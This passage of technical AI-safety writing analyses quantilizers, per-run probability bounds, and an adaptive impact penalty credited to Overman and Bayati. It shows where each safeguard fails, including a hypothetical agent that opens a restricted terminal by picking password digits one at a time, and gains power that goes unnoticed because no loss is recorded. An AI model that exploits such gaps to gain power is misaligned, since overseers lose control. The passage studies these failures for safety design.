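| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
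| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

The problem is worse if the danger lies in a combination of choices. Suppose the terminal again has a 30-digit binary password, and the base distribution picks each digit by tossing a coin, so it opens the terminal about once in a billion tries. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ that chooses one digit at a time always picks the digit it prefers. If its task favours the password's digits, it opens the terminal every time, although it has only doubled the probability of each digit and may know nothing about the terminal. Quantilizing once over complete sequences would keep the probability below two in a billion.

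A bound for a whole run is possible without a model of the environment. The environment's part of a run's probability is the same for the agent and the base distribution, so it cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{P_{\text{agent}}(\text{run})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{run})}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{p(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If the agent keeps this product at or below $1/q$ in every possible run, its expected cost for the whole run is at most $1/q$ times the base's, in any environment. But this leaves it little freedom. With $q=0.01$, the limit is 100, so the agent could freely decide only six coin tosses, because $2^6$ is 64 and $2^7$ is 128. If it divided the same allowance evenly among 1,000 choices, it could make each preferred action only about 0.5% more likely than under the base distribution.

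A looser restriction would limit how often the agent visits each state relative to the base distribution. This is enough for any cost that adds up state by state. But the agent needs a transition model to calculate how often it will visit a state, so the limit could again fail to cover a route that the model can't represent.

### Adjusting a penalty after observed losses

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a different guarantee for penalties similar to AUP. They replace attainable utilities with arbitrary scores, which can come from people, simple rules or other AI systems. The penalty is again the total absolute change compared with a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. They do not divide it by SCALE, because they adjust its strictness $\lambda$ instead. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and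 updates $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designers accept and $\eta$ is the step size. The agent becomes more cautious when the loss is above $\alpha$ and less cautious when it is below.

Adding up these adjustments shows that the total loss in excess of $\alpha$ per step is $(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/\eta$. If every action except the baseline has a positive penalty, and there are finitely many states and actions, then above some level $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses the baseline. Its loss is then 0 and $\lambda$ falls again, so $\lambda$ never rises more than $\eta$ above $\bar\lambda$, provided that it does not start higher. The average loss over $n$ steps is therefore at most

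$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\eta=0.3$, $\bar\lambda=3$ and $\lambda_0=0$, the bound after 300 steps is about 0.087. The proof uses no world model and no assumptions about how the environment behaves.

It does assume that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, which is false in the desk example. If the scores are attainable utilities from the agent's model, the penalty for going to the desk is 0, and increasing $\lambda$ has no effect. If a slight change in one of the scores made the penalty 0.001, $\lambda$ would have to reach 200 to outweigh a reward of 0.2. Starting from 0 with the same $\eta$ and $\alpha$, this would take at least 702 visits with the maximum loss. Scores from someone who knows about the terminal could deter the agent much sooner.

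The method also needs someone to observe the loss. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds with limited delays and random errors in these observations. But if nobody notices that the agent has gained power, the system records a loss of 0 and relaxes the penalty. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average. A single visit to the terminal could have permanent effects but add only 1/300 to the average loss over 300 steps.
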